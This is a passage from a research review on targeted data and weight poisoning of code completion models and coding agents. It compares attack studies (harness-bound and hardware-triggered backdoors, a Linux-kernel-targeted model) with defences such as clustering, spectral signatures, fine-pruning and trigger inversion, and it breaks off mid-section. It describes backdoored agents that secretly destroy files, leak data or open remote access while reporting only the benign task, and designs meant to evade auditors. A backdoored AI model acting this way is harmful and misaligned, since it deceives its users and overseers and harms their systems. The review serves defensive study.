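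A smaller model can respond just as selectively to a trigger. Tran and colleagues also tried their layout trigger on CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat, which they describe as a smaller model that performs comparably to larger ones. For one vulnerability, improper input validation, the model wrote vulnerable code in 97.6% of cases with the trigger and 2.8% without it. The corresponding rates were 95.4% and 4.0% for a second code model, and 82.5% and 9.1% for a third. The models differ in family as well as size.

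Within one model family, *Kerkoporta* found that a backdoor tied to one agent setup succeeded 95.0% of the time at 9 billion parameters, compared with 62.8% at 4 billion. The larger model also had more false triggers (5.0% against 0.0%). *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which uses input length as its trigger, reports that both small and large models can learn this trigger. It compares model sizes only on attack success and clean-task accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the backdoor activates less often in larger models when the length condition isn't met.

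Measuring how model size affects leakage would take a large test. Suppose a small model has a false-trigger rate of 1% and a larger one 0.5%. Telling them apart would take about 4,700 independent trials per model, by the formula used earlier for completion quality. The trials would also have to include difficult cases, such as forks and projects with similar module names. Souly and colleagues tested phrases resembling their trigger but did not compare the results across model sizes.

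The evidence therefore doesn't show that backdoors leak less beyond their targets in larger models. No published study appears to have poisoned several sizes of one code completion model against the same repository and measured leakage, so there is no basis for adjusting the 2021 leakage rates for a modern model's size.

### Whether the behaviour survives later training

Developers usually train a model further before releasing it, and may use examples of good answers, people's preferences between answers, or tasks that a program can check. Poison in public code matters much less if this training removes its effects.

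*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, raised the concern that larger models would retain backdoors better. Its models wrote secure code when the prompt gave one year and vulnerable code when it gave the next. According to Bowen and colleagues, the study found that safety training was less effective at removing this behaviour from larger models. But the study trained the backdoor into finished models, so its method is closer to weight poisoning than to an attacker adding files to a pretraining corpus.

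Hu and colleagues tested poisoned pretraining data by training models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then gave each model three stages of clean training, first on examples of good answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally with reinforcement learning on shell tasks. The table shows averages over three training runs for each size.

| Trigger | Parameters | Success per attempt after the first stage | Success per attempt after all stages | At least one success in 32 attempts after all stages |
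|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company name in a path | 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 0.7% | 13.1% |
| | 1.7 billion | 14.1% | 10.9% | 51.9% |
| | 4 billion | 48.7% | 50.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.2% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| | 1.7 billion | 0.8% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| | 4 billion | 2.2% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

The larger models were clearly more dangerous at the end of training. All three sizes were trained on the same text and the same poison, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models better retain a rarely seen association through later training.

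However, most of the difference between sizes was already present after the first stage. After that stage, with the company name as the trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's success rate per attempt fell by about a quarter, while the 4-billion-parameter model's did not fall. The larger models may therefore have learned the rule better during pretraining, kept more of it through the first stage, or both. Measurements taken right after pretraining don't settle this, because the models had not yet learned the test's request format.

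Results also varied widely between training runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the company name, final success per attempt ranged from 1.5% to 25.7%. The 4-billion-parameter runs ranged from 37.2% to 61.8%, so this variation alone doesn't explain the gap between the two sizes.

The paper's headline figure of about 92% counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produces the command. That is reasonable for an agent that encounters the trigger repeatedly, since one success may compromise the machine. The rate per attempt, which was 50.9% for the same model, is more relevant to a code completion model that shows one suggestion.

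Success also depended heavily on the prompt or the training run. If each attempt with the 1.7-billion-parameter model had an independent 10.9% chance of success, about 97% of prompts would have produced at least one success in 32 attempts, but only 51.9% did. An auditor who tried the same few prompts many times could easily miss a backdoor that other prompts would reveal.

Souly and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model with a backdoor that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. Further pretraining on clean text slowly reduced the attack's success, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier training. They didn't repeat the test at other model sizes.

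In the experiments by Aghakhani and colleagues, attacks generally succeeded less often as training continued, even though the poisoned files were still in the data. After three passes over the data, the 2021-style attack succeeded on 36.9% of test files with the 350-million-parameter model and 28.8% with the 2.7-billion-parameter model, so the larger model was no better at retaining the poisoned behavior. However, continued training on the same poisoned set is a different test from later training on clean data.

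The evidence that model size affects the attack is stronger for persistence than for selectivity, but most of it comes from experiments that used a fixed malicious command and models with at most 4 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues say it is still unknown whether an attack that makes an agent insert vulnerabilities suited to each codebase would be as persistent. *Kerkoporta* found that backdoors in its 4- and 9-billion-parameter agents survived reinforcement learning almost unchanged, but its attackers had poisoned the finished models and also controlled the later training.

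For a targeted attack on code completion, the content of later training probably matters as much as its length. As in the earlier counting example, clean code from other projects may reduce leakage without weakening the rule for the target, so more general training could make the attack more selective. Fine-tuning on the target's own reviewed code should in principle work better, because it would show the model the project's module names and headers alongside secure choices. However, projects contain few such choices, and nobody appears to have tested how many are needed to undo the attack or whether that number grows with model size.

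## Coding agents compromised for particular users or environments

A code completer's insecure suggestion has no effect until a developer accepts it. In a coding agent, however, the model writes tool calls, which are structured requests to do things like read a file or run a command, and the harness carries them out, often with the developer's permissions. A compromised model can therefore do damage in the middle of a task, before there is any code to review. *Kerkoporta* gives the example of an agent that searches a project for unfinished to-do notes, runs the attacker's action alongside the search, and mentions only the search in its final message.

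The harness also gives the model more information that could identify a target, including file paths, which often contain a project's name or the developer's account name, and a list of available tools. The poisoned agents that Hu and colleagues trained, for instance, reacted to a company's name in a path. A tool list is a more dependable clue than the module names in the 2021 study, because the harness supplies it whatever file the developer is working on. But it usually identifies a large group, such as everyone who uses one product.

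### An attack that works in only one harness

The attack in *Kerkoporta* is weight poisoning. The attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) and publishes the altered version, but cannot control who downloads it or which harness they use.

A team from Northeastern University and Microsoft poisoned Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, which have 4 and 9 billion parameters and can run on ordinary hardware. The models learned to take a harmful action when a keyword appeared in a tool's output, such as the text of a file. Depending on the version, the action destroyed the developer's files, leaked information or gave the attacker remote access.

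To bind the attack to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, the team added a second condition, that the harness offer a particular tool only Claude Code has. The attack success rates in the table come from trials with the keyword, and the false-trigger rates come from trials without it. Pi is an open-source harness.

| Harness | 4B success | 4B false triggers | 9B success | 9B false triggers |
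|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with the tool | 62.8% | 0.0% | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Code without the tool | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Pi | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% |

Removing one tool from Claude Code stopped the attack in both models, even with the keyword present. The models had therefore learned to depend on the tool, and the rest of Claude Code's instructions weren't enough to trigger the attack. None of the three conditions tested Pi with the tool added, so it's unclear whether the tool would also have been enough in another harness.

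Because of this dependence, the backdoor would probably stop working if an update renamed the tool or a company switched it off. But many companies connect their agents to internal systems through their own tools. A backdoor triggered by a company-specific tool name would target a far smaller group than the users of Claude Code, though the team didn't test one.

### The planted keyword

In the 2021 attack, the victim's code already contained everything that activated the bad suggestion. The *Kerkoporta* attack also requires the agent to read a keyword that the victim has no reason to write. For the tests on unfamiliar code, the team added the keyword to five widely used open-source repositories. A real attacker would have to place it where the victim's agent would read it, which requires a second kind of access and leaves foreign text that somebody could find.

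The success rates don't measure how often the agent would encounter the keyword. Suppose developers run 1,000 sessions with the 9B model in Claude Code, and the keyword appears in one of them. At the measured rates, the attack would succeed as intended about once. The model would also attempt the harmful action in about 50 of the other sessions, if each session resembled one of the team's trials. Someone would probably discover such a backdoor before it reached its target. The 4B model would succeed less often, but it had no false triggers in these tests.

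False triggers can also be concentrated in one repository, which an average doesn't show. In one version of the attack not bound to a harness, the 9B model had a false-trigger rate of 5% across five repositories, with 25% in one and none in the other four. The paper doesn't explain what was different about the repository with the false triggers.

Even without binding, the attack worked better in some harnesses than in others. The team trained the models on recordings from Claude Code, then tried them in other harnesses.

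| Harness | 4B success | 9B success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 97.0% | 91.0% |
| Pi | 74.0% | 77.0% |
| Codex CLI | 37.3% | 63.0% |

Pi's tool for running commands resembles Claude Code's, but Codex CLI, OpenAI's harness, expects commands in a different format. The team thinks this difference explains most of the drop. An attacker who wants to reach everyone may therefore mainly reach users of the harness in the training data. This selectivity is weak, though, because the attack still succeeded in more than a third of trials in the least similar harness.

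### Matched clean examples and the share of poison

For each poisoned recording of an agent at work, the team also added the clean recording it was made from, which has neither the keyword nor the harmful action. These contrast examples resemble the poisoned recordings more closely than random clean code does.

Binding the attack to a harness takes more matched examples, because the model has to learn that neither the keyword nor the tool is enough by itself. The training data in *Kerkoporta* therefore included cases with only the keyword and cases with only the tool. The 2021 study had no equivalent of the tool-only cases. All the main experiments in *Kerkoporta* used matched examples, so they don't show how much less selective the attack would have been without these examples.

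Matched examples also make the poison a smaller part of the training data. Let $\rho$ be the number of poisoned samples divided by the number of ordinary clean ones, and $c$ the number of matched clean samples for each poisoned one. For every ordinary sample there are then $\rho$ poisoned samples and $c\rho$ matched ones, and the poisoned share of the whole is

$$p = \frac{\rho}{1 + (1 + c)\rho}$$

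With $\rho = 0.5$ and $c = 1$, this gives $0.5/2$, or 25%. Without the matched examples, the share would be a third.

The attack needed a share of this size to work outside the training tasks. When $\rho$ was 10% or less, meaning at most about 8% of the data was poisoned, the information-leaking version never succeeded in the five unfamiliar repositories. The table shows the range of average success rates across both models and all three kinds of harm.

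| $\rho$ | Poisoned share of all samples | Success on tasks like the training ones | Success in unfamiliar repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16.7% | 85.9–100% | 32.7–63.4% |
| 50% | 25% | 85.9–100% | 84.1–94.8% |

On familiar tasks, the lower dose seemed about as effective as the higher one. An evaluation using only those tasks would have greatly overestimated how often the lower dose worked in real use.

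Comparing the 25% share of poisoned data in *Kerkoporta* with the 0.1% that Hu and colleagues used in pretraining is misleading, because the 25% was roughly 1,200 recordings in a small dataset and the 0.1% was about 500,000 documents. The *Kerkoporta* team kept the clean data at about 2,400 recordings, so the number and the share of poisoned samples rose together, and the results don't show which of the two mattered. If the share mattered, someone poisoning a shared fine-tuning dataset would have to supply a conspicuous part of it. If only the number mattered, a larger dataset would hide the poison much better.

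The attack also depended on the models writing out their reasoning before they act, and the backdoored models mentioned the trigger there. When the team trained versions without this reasoning, success in unfamiliar repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the 4B model and from 84.1% to zero for the 9B model. Defenders who read the reasoning of a model like this have a chance of catching the backdoor. This may not work for other models, since researchers have also built backdoors that leave the visible reasoning looking harmless.

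### Lost ability and partial recovery

The table shows how much ability the *Kerkoporta* models lost through poisoning and how much they regained during brief reinforcement learning. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from Python repositories, and TerminalBench-Lite tests agents that work through a command line.

| Model | Stage | SWE-bench Verified | TerminalBench-Lite | Attack success |
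|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Original | 42.9% | 31.0% | |
| | After poisoning | 38.1% | 24.1% | 94.8% |
| | After reinforcement learning | 40.9% | 35.6% | 96.2% |
| 9B | Original | 54.3% | 40.9% | |
| | After poisoning | 47.4% | 35.8% | 84.1% |
| | After reinforcement learning | 47.3% | 36.5% | 83.8% |

The smaller model recovered more than half of its loss on SWE-bench and finished ahead of the original on the terminal tasks. The larger one barely recovered by these scores. The team's more favourable conclusion, that reinforcement learning restores most or all of the lost ability, relies on a second set of scores that excludes runs over the time limit. By that measure, the 9B model finished at 57.9% on SWE-bench, close to the original's 59.2%.

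Leaving out the runs that timed out helps to show what went wrong, since poisoning raised the 9B model's SWE-bench timeouts from 46 to 92. The team suspects that fine-tuning taught the model to reason for longer. But a developer whose agent runs out of time still has an unsolved problem, so the scores that include timeouts better describe what a user would experience.

The poisoned 4B model scored higher than the original on terminal tasks, but it had also received extra reinforcement learning, so the improvement doesn't show that the backdoor did no harm to performance. An honest publisher could have given the original the same training without the poison. Still, someone choosing between the two downloads might pick the poisoned model because it scored higher on one popular kind of test.

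The experiments showed no consistent effect of model size. In unfamiliar repositories, the two models were compared on three kinds of harm, each with two amounts of poisoned data. The attack success rate was higher for the larger model in three of these six comparisons and for the smaller model in the other three.

### Code that depends on the hardware

*FloatDoor*, from the University of Lübeck, uses a condition that isn't in the text at all, the computing platform that runs the model.

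The attack exploits rounding. Computers store most fractions only approximately, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digits of the result. In the usual 64-bit format,

$$(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001$$

$$0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6$$

Different chips and software libraries add the same numbers in different orders. A language model given the same prompt on two platforms therefore computes internal values that differ, usually by a tiny amount. The attacker trains one small addition to the weights to amplify this difference into a clear signal, and a second to write insecure code when the signal indicates the target platform. In the training data, each prompt has an insecure answer for the target platform and a secure one for the others, so the model can only use the platform to decide which to give.

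The attacker must know which model the victim will run, be able to alter the copy the victim downloads, and have access to the target platform and at least one other. The share of vulnerable code rose by 37.3 points on the target platform, compared with the 3.9 points mentioned earlier on a platform that represented a security auditor's. The model was also reportedly three times as likely to write vulnerable code on the target platform. If that compares the two platforms after the attack, the figures imply that about 13% of the model's code was vulnerable before the attack, rising to 50% on the target platform and 17% on the other.

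An auditor with different hardware would see only the rise from 13% to 17%. To detect it reliably, they would need an unaltered copy of the model for comparison and about 1,300 independent samples from each model, by the formula used earlier for completion quality. Testing general ability would help little, because scores on two standard knowledge and reasoning tests were similar across platforms. Searching the prompts for a suspicious phrase would not help either, because they don't contain one.

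The backdoor depends on the platform running the model, which may not be the developer's own computer. If a company uses a model hosted by someone else, the backdoor would target everyone whose requests that host handles on the same kind of hardware. The group could be narrower for unusual chips. The experiments included processors that Amazon and Alibaba designed for their own data centres, and a backdoor tuned to one of those would mostly affect one cloud provider's customers, which is still a much larger group than a single developer.

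The signal is also fragile. *FloatDoor* reports that changes to the weights can alter the rounding pattern, so the attack leaves the model's first layers untouched. A victim who fine-tuned those layers might accidentally weaken the attack.

### A backdoor for the Linux kernel

Unlike these two studies, *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* targeted a named repository, using weight poisoning. Mada, a researcher at AISLE, which sells AI security products, fine-tuned five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, with 8 to 117 billion parameters. The models learned to repair security flaws in any code, and to add one extra line when the code belonged to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The line was a harmless debugging message that stood in for a real vulnerability.

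All five models added the line in every kernel test and in none of the others. They also fixed the original flaw correctly every time, so a reviewer who checked only that fix would have approved the change. Mada puts the computing cost at about $30.

On paper, this is much more selective than even the weight-poisoned GPT-2 of 2021, and it needed no planted keyword. Of Mada's 328 outside tests, 162 used other C projects and other operating systems' kernels, which are a harder comparison than random files. With no leaks in 162 independent tests, the true leak rate for such code would probably be below about 2%.

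However, some of those projects, including FreeBSD and OpenSSL, had also supplied the contrast examples, so the models had been trained not to target them. Mada reports no separate result for projects that were entirely new to the models, and Krčo and colleagues' speech experiments showed how much leakage can rise on a collection that the model hasn't trained on.

It's also unclear which cues the models used to recognise kernel code. Mada attributes the recognition to file paths and coding style, but he made the contrast examples by moving the same flaws and repairs into other projects, so the path was an especially strong clue. The 463 tests on kernel files absent from training covered only four files. The published examples pair a real kernel path with a short generic function that isn't in the real file. Mada doesn't describe a test with the paths removed, which would show whether the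 models could recognise kernel code by its style.

The kernel is an easy target in one respect, because its code is public, enormous and almost certainly familiar to every model he used. A model would recognise much less of the code in a small private project. The outside tests also don't appear to have included modified copies of the kernel, such as those in Android phones, which a backdoor like this would probably also affect.

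The test shows that a current model can tie an unwanted edit to one very distinctive codebase. The model only copied a fixed line, so the test leaves open whether it could write a real vulnerability to fit each file as reliably. Nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment that targets a named developer.

### How a compromised model reaches developers

All of these attacks depend on someone installing altered weights. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft's account of supply-chain attacks on coding agents, describes poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a trained model) and poisoned datasets as ways to get malicious code to run. Publishing a poisoned checkpoint is weight poisoning, and publishing a poisoned dataset is data poisoning. Three of the Microsoft researchers also worked on *Kerkoporta*, so the two accounts aren't independent evidence of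 the danger.

Attackers already use model-sharing sites. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) describes five malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest such site. The five had been downloaded a total of 2,428 times by 27 November. Three were designed to make coding agents download and run an attacker's program. But the malicious instructions were in the chat template, a small script packaged with the model that prepares each prompt, not in the trained weights. Anyone can read the script, so the instructions are much easier to find than a backdoor learned in training. The three models aimed at agents also responded to a very common opening for a question, so they weren't selective. The security company malspark found the five by scanning all 3.27 million public model repositories on the site, but this scan couldn't have ruled out backdoors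 in the weights.

No comparable case is known for a popular model. In *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (July 2026), Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, notes that there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models. It also argues that nobody can reliably detect backdoors, particularly those aimed at one end user. The lack of known cases is therefore less reassuring than it would be for ordinary software.

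The same month, news sites reported that Katie Paxton-Fear had planted a vulnerability in an open-weight model for less than $100. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) identifies her as a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep. Antipov (2026) reports in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта*, published on a Russian security news site, that the work took about an hour and ten training examples. The model then regularly wrote code that could let an attacker run commands remotely.

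The effect doesn't seem to have been selective, which makes this closer to an untargeted attack, although the reports call it a backdoor. Antipov writes that the vulnerability kept appearing with new requests and in unfamiliar subject areas, and he mentions no condition that switched it on. He also doesn't give a success rate or say how often the model wrote safe code. The experiment is evidence that altering a model is cheap, which Mada's $30 test supports, but it doesn't show what it costs to confine the change to one target. Paxton-Fear said that larger models were easier to alter than small ones, but the two sizes in *Kerkoporta* showed no such pattern.

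In an earlier demonstration in the same report, David Kaplan, who leads AI security research at the company Origin, built a model that stole data when it worked on drug development. It sent the data out through an email tool without telling the user. Because the theft depended on the subject of the work, the attacker wouldn't have needed to know the name of any company, repository or developer. Antipov gives no figures for how often the attack worked, or for how often the model sent out data from other kinds of work.

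## Detecting and removing poison in data and weights

A company that trains a code completion model can search its training files for poison, and anyone who has the finished weights can try to remove what the model learned from it. Schuster and colleagues tested both approaches in 2021 and found neither good enough, because the searches flagged huge numbers of clean files and cleaning the weights made the models noticeably worse. Targeting does give defenders one advantage, since some of the poisoned files have to contain text that identifies the target, and a defender who knows the target can search for that text.

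Cruder checks don't help much. The 2021 data-poisoning attacks added at least 800 files, with about 180,000 lines of code on average. A single repository holding all of them would look unusual, since only 1.5% of repositories had more or bigger files. But repositories with over 180,000 lines supplied about 42% of the code in the training corpus, so a company could hardly drop them all. High confidence isn't a reliable sign of poisoning either, because even a clean model suggests `np` after `import numpy as` with almost 100% confidence.

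### Activation clustering

When a model reads a file, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, called an internal representation. Activation clustering relies on the idea that a poisoned file leads the model to its prediction by a different route from a clean file, and that the difference is visible in these numbers. The version that Schuster and colleagues tested works as follows:

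1. Run each file through the poisoned model and record the output of the last hidden layer.
2. Compress each list to ten numbers that capture independent patterns of variation between files.
3. Divide the files into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that puts each file in the group with the nearest average, recalculates the averages and repeats until the groups stop changing.
4. Label one group as poisoned and flag every file in it.

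K-means with two clusters splits the corpus into two groups even if it contains no poison. The split may then reflect something harmless, such as file length or subject.

### Spectral signatures

The spectral signature method gives each file a score instead of putting it in a group. It starts with the same kind of representation, $r_i$ for file $i$, and subtracts the average over all files, $\bar{r}$. It then finds the direction $v$ in which the representations vary most (the top singular vector, in mathematical terms). A file's score is its squared distance from the average along that direction:

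$$\tau_i = \big((r_i - \bar{r}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

The method flags files whose scores exceed a threshold.

Suppose a representation has only two numbers, nine clean files are at (0, 0), and one poisoned file is at (10, 0). The average is (1, 0), and all the variation is in the first number. Each clean file scores 1 and the poisoned file scores 81, so it is easy to find.

Now suppose the second number reflects the length of the file and is evenly spread from −20 to 20 across the clean files, while the poisoned file stays at (10, 0). Most of the variation is in the second number, so $v$ points that way and the poisoned file scores zero. The method works only if poison is one of the main ways the files differ, and ordinary code differs in many ways.

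### The 2021 results

Both methods needed examples of poisoned files. Schuster and colleagues assumed an extremely strong defender who already had bait-containing files from the attacker's poisoning set. The table shows how many poisoned files each method found and how many clean files it wrongly flagged.

| Model | Attack | Bait | Clustering: poisoned found | Clustering: clean flagged | Spectral: poisoned found | Spectral: clean flagged |
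|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Untargeted | ECB | 86.0% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 83.2% |
| | | SSLv3 | 75.0% | 45.0% | 43.0% | 48.8% |
| | Targeted | ECB | 92.3% | 41.2% | 82.7% | 89.8% |
| | | SSLv3 | 73.0% | 42.9% | 57.0% | 57.2% |
| Pythia | Untargeted | ECB | 100.0% | 87.5% | 39.0% | 54.8% |
| | | SSLv3 | 100.0% | 33.6% | 98.0% | 20.5% |
| | Targeted | ECB | 100.0% | 54.9% | 42.3% | 50.1% |
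| | | SSLv3 | 99.7% | 44.5% | 100.0% | 17.8% |

In six of the eight tests, spectral signatures flagged a larger share of the clean files than of the poisoned ones, so a random choice of files would have done as well or better. Activation clustering did better than chance in all eight, but it flagged at least a third of the clean files each time.

Finding 92.3% of the poison in the targeted ECB attack on GPT-2 sounds useful until the size of a real corpus is taken into account. Suppose a corpus has one million files, 1,600 of them poisoned, and clustering performs as it did in that test:

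| | Files | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 998,400 | about 411,000 |
| Poisoned | 1,600 | about 1,480 |

Fewer than 0.4% of the flagged files are poisoned, so a reviewer would have to read about 280 of them to find one, compared with 625 files picked at random. Even the best result in the first table, for spectral signatures against the targeted SSLv3 attack on Pythia, would give about 178,000 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of the flagged files would be poisoned.

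The company could delete every flagged file without reading any, but it would lose 41% of its clean data and still have about 120 poisoned files. The 2021 study didn't retrain the models on filtered data, so it doesn't show whether an attack would still work after the deletion.

### Later tests on code models

In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) tested both methods on three small models that write Python from English descriptions. The poison replaced secure answers with insecure ones and left the descriptions unchanged, so it had no trigger. Improta measured detection by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a method finds most of the poison and most of what it flags is poisoned. The best F1 was 0.34 for spectral signatures and 0.40 for clustering, both with an unrealistic 20% of the data poisoned. On entirely clean data, one version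 of clustering flagged 61% of the samples.

A static analyser did better. Improta used Semgrep's scanner, which compares code with a list of known insecure patterns and doesn't need the model. In a set of 1,200 samples, it found 35 of the 60 poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 80 clean ones. With 240 poisoned samples, it found 149 and wrongly flagged 38 clean ones.

None of this poison was aimed at a particular victim, but static analysis should find baits in a targeted attack just as well, because the insecure line is in the file whichever project's name appears above it. Some of its false alarms also do less harm. If a company removes every file that chooses ECB, it will remove some that weren't poisoned, but those files would also have trained the model to suggest ECB. Static analysis finds only the baits that its rules describe, however, and attackers can disguise insecure code.

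*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* examines whether spectral signatures failed on code because researchers used the wrong settings. They usually score files along the ten directions of greatest variation and remove 1.5 times as many files as they think the attacker poisoned. The study compared 28 combinations of settings against three kinds of trigger, each at three poisoning rates, by removing the flagged files, retraining the model and checking whether the attack still worked.

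Better settings sometimes made a large difference. Against one trigger, with 5% of the data poisoned, the attack success rate after filtering was 100% with the usual settings and 4.3% with the best ones. In another case, the best settings reduced the rate only from 100% to 99%. The paper reports improvement in six of the nine cases, by an average of about 42 percentage points, but its results show a lower success rate in only five.

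These are the best settings in hindsight, but a defender would have to choose settings without knowing the attack, and the right choice depended on how much of the data was poisoned. With 1% poisoned, using ten or more directions reduced the attack's average success to 10.8%, compared with 97.8% for three or fewer. With 5% or 10% poisoned, fewer directions did slightly better, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

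The study also found that the share of poison removed, the usual measure of such a defence, only weakly predicted whether the attack still worked afterwards (a correlation of 0.31). The share of the remaining files that were clean predicted this much better (0.76). An attack may therefore still work even when a filter finds 92% of the poison.

In a smaller test on Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a more recent model, the improved settings halved the success rates of two attacks, from 25% to 12.5% and from 100% to 50%. The third attack's success rate stayed at 100%. All these experiments used models that summarise code, with triggers that the attacker had inserted. They didn't include code completion or poison aimed at one repository or developer. Each setting also removed 10% or 15% of the training data, which is at least 100,000 files in the million-file example.

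### Searching for one target's features

A general-purpose detector must find poison without a description of it. Someone protecting a single project has more information to search with, because the files that train the model to make the insecure suggestion contain the features the attacker uses to target that project.

Comparing whole files with the target project's code is not enough to detect poison. Schuster and colleagues took five poisoning sets from their attacks on Pythia and used MOSS, a program for finding copied code, to compare each set with the files of the project it targeted. MOSS matched an average of 42 lines, compared with 46 for equally large sets of random training files. A poisoned file may contain only a line or two from the target, with ordinary code from elsewhere making up the rest, so it is no more similar to the target overall than a random training file is.

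They suggested a better search that extracts distinctive features from the target, as an attacker would, and then looks for other files in the corpus that contain them. They expected this to work but did not test it.

The million-file example shows why it is promising. Suppose 800 of the 1,600 poisoned files contain the feature and the bait, and the other 800 are contrast examples with neither. Suppose the feature also appears in 0.1% of clean files, the rate measured for basicRAT's header pattern. A search for the feature finds all 800 bait files and about 1,000 clean ones, so 44% of the results are poisoned. If 2% of those clean files choose an encryption mode, limiting the search to files that do leaves about 20 clean ones, and nearly 98% of the results are poisoned. The search misses the contrast examples, but these teach the model to make the secure choice.

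The attacker needs a feature that is rare outside the target, and that rarity also makes the poisoned files easy to find. A feature shared with many other projects would hide them better, but the attack would then reach those projects too. Searching for rare features would give less clear results if the target were a library or a project with many forks.

The bigger problem is that each possible target needs a separate search. Schuster and colleagues point out that this doesn't scale, and that targets are not always public or known in advance. The company training a model doesn't know the module names in other companies' private code, and the owners of that code usually can't see the training corpus.

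The model's developer could instead start from the insecure setting and list the names unusually strongly associated with it. In the earlier counting example, one module name appears in 800 files that choose ECB and in none that make the secure choice, so the list would include the target's name even if nobody had thought to search for it. The list would also include names from any project that uses ECB throughout by mistake, so a person would have to check it. The 2021 study suggests looking for files with many references to a known bait, but it doesn't test this or the search for associated names.

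### Fine-pruning

Fine-pruning is meant to repair a poisoned model without finding the files that poisoned it. It assumes that the bad behaviour depends partly on units (individual numbers in a layer's output) that are mostly inactive when the model processes normal code. The defender runs clean code through the model, removes the least active units, and then trains the model on clean code to recover lost quality. For GPT-2, Schuster and colleagues removed 80% of the units in the last layer's representation.

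The table shows how often the models ranked the bait first before and after fine-pruning. It leaves out the ECB attack on Pythia's training data, which had not worked even before fine-pruning.

| Model | Poisoning | Bait | Target | Elsewhere | Top-5 accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Weights | ECB | 73.6% → 0.0% | 0.3% → 0.0% | 90.3% |
| | | SSLv3 | 69.6% → 3.3% | 0.8% → 3.9% | 90.4% |
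| | Data | ECB | 49.5% → 0.0% | 22.0% → 0.0% | 90.4% |
| | | SSLv3 | 46.3% → 0.0% | 25.0% → 0.0% | 90.3% |
| Pythia | Weights | ECB | 27.3% → 6.2% | 0.8% → 0.5% | 82.4% |
| | | SSLv3 | 58.2% → 33.7% | 3.3% → 0.0% | 82.4% |
| | Data | SSLv3 | 96.7% → 33.3% | 11.7% → 1.3% | 81.6% |

Fine-pruning almost completely removed the attacks on GPT-2. Weight poisoning with the SSLv3 bait had also made the model less likely to suggest the insecure SSLv3 to users outside the target, and fine-pruning reversed this. The figure for those users rose from 0.8% to 3.9%, close to the clean model's 3.0%.

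The repair worked much less well on Pythia. SSLv3 was still the first suggestion in a third of the target's files, though it had almost disappeared everywhere else. A defender who tested the repaired model only on other projects would think the attack was gone, when it had become more selective.

Fine-pruning substantially reduced the models' general quality. The study reports losses in top-5 accuracy of up to 2.3 percentage points for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Pythia, though its results table implies slightly larger losses of up to 2.5 and 7.1. The 2.3-point loss was about three times the average loss that weight poisoning had caused in GPT-2. A company that fine-pruned every model as a precaution would make suggestions worse for all its users, even though the models might not be poisoned.

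The study doesn't report how much of the benefit came from pruning and how much from the extra training. This matters for targeted attacks because extra training on other projects' code might by itself have left much of the attack in place.

Fine-pruning also requires access to the weights and a trustworthy set of clean code, so a developer who uses a completion model through a company's servers can't do it.

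### Triggers that arise without an attacker

A defender can also search a model for text that makes it misbehave. This is called trigger inversion. For a suspect output $y$, the search looks for the piece of text $t$ that, when added to ordinary inputs $x$, does most to push the model $f$ towards that output:

$$t_y = \arg\min_t \; \mathbb{E}_x \big[ L(f(x \oplus t),\, y) \big]$$

Here $x \oplus t$ is the input $x$ with the text $t$ added, and $L$ measures how far the model's answer is from $y$. If a short $t$ reliably makes the model answer $y$ whatever the rest of the input contains, $t$ may be a backdoor trigger.

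However, a model can have such triggers even if nobody poisoned it. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for them in normally trained code models across 44 combinations of model, task and output, and found them to be widespread, including in large models. They trace some of these triggers to accidental patterns in the training data, such as a variable name that appears mostly in code with one label. The natural triggers were weaker than deliberate ones but still strong enough to matter.

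The result of a search for poison can be hard to interpret. Suppose an auditor finds that a project's module name makes a completion model suggest ECB. An attacker may have poisoned the training data, or the model may have learned the habit from the project's developers, who had used ECB for years. The model's behaviour could look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the auditor would need to see which training files contain the name and who wrote them.

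Natural triggers are also a problem for methods like clustering. Chen and colleagues found that inputs containing them were deeply mixed with clean inputs in the model's internal representations. Unlearning, which retrains a model to stop reacting to a trigger the defender has already found, was effective against natural triggers. The other defences they tried gave inconsistent results.

The detector ScanNBT found a wider variety of triggers than the best earlier tool for code models, with about the same success rate per trigger. This helps because defenders can only make a model unlearn the triggers they know about.

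Chen and colleagues' tasks were finding defects, searching for code, summarising it and repairing it. They didn't test code completion or look for triggers that identify a particular repository or developer. In principle, trigger inversion could recover a target's module name from a poisoned completion model, but the defender would first have to guess which insecure suggestion to search for.

### Tracing a bad suggestion to its source

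Once a developer has reported an insecure suggestion, a defender knows what kind of poison to look for. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, use this in CodeTracer, a tool that starts from one bad completion and looks for the fine-tuning files that caused it. It works in three stages:

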